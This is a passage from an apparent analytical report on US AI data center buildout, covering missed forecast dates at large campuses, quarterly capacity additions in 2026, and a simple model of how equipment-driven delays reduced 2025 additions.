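| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.81–0.95 GW in late November |
| Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026 |

None of the five clearly met its forecast date. New Carlisle's two-month difference is within the error of Epoch AI's method, and Microsoft's campus was a borderline case from the start. Meta's total fell partly because Epoch AI removed several buildings from its count in April, after learning they were not used as it had assumed. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) also records a four-month change to the expected date for Abilene's last two buildings. The largest projects often ran a few months late, but total US capacity could still grow quickly because developers had started many more projects than before.

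### Has growth slowed?

The evidence for a slowdown is weak. Developers added 2.2 GW in the first quarter of 2026, barely more than the quarterly average of 2.1 GW in 2025. If that pace had continued, additions for the year would have been 8.8 GW, almost no increase from 2025. Meeting the year's schedule of 13.6 GW would take an average of 3.8 GW in each remaining quarter.

Capacity grew much faster in the autumn at the sites that Epoch AI tracks. *AI data centers updates* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists increases at five US campuses between October 19 and November 5, totaling 592 MW of IT power, or roughly 770 MW of facility power. At the average pace of 2025, the whole country would have added about 420 MW in those 18 days. Large buildings open in bursts and several of the dates are estimates, so this pace can't be reliably extended to a full year. The increases do suggest that the first quarter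 was not the start of a lasting slowdown.

How much faster growth would have been without the shortage depends on what happens to late projects. Suppose that 72 percent of each year's scheduled capacity opens on time, the other 28 percent opens a year later, and schedules grow by a third each year. The previous year's schedule is then 75 percent of the current one, so the capacity that opens is:

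0.72 + 0.28 × 0.75 = 0.93 of the current year's schedule

Late projects from the previous year offset most of the current year's delays. Under these assumptions, eliminating every delay would have raised US additions in 2025 from 8.5 GW to about 9.1 GW. If equipment caused half of the delays, it reduced that year's additions by about 0.3 GW. The reduction would be larger if more late projects were eventually canceled.

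Delay statistics don't count capacity that equipment shortages led developers to postpone or drop before they announced a schedule. A developer who learns that a turbine will arrive in 2031 can announce a 2033 opening, and the project counts as on time if it opens that year. Others build a smaller campus or give up before announcing one. The capacity they leave unbuilt could be larger than the 0.3 GW, but no public source measures it.
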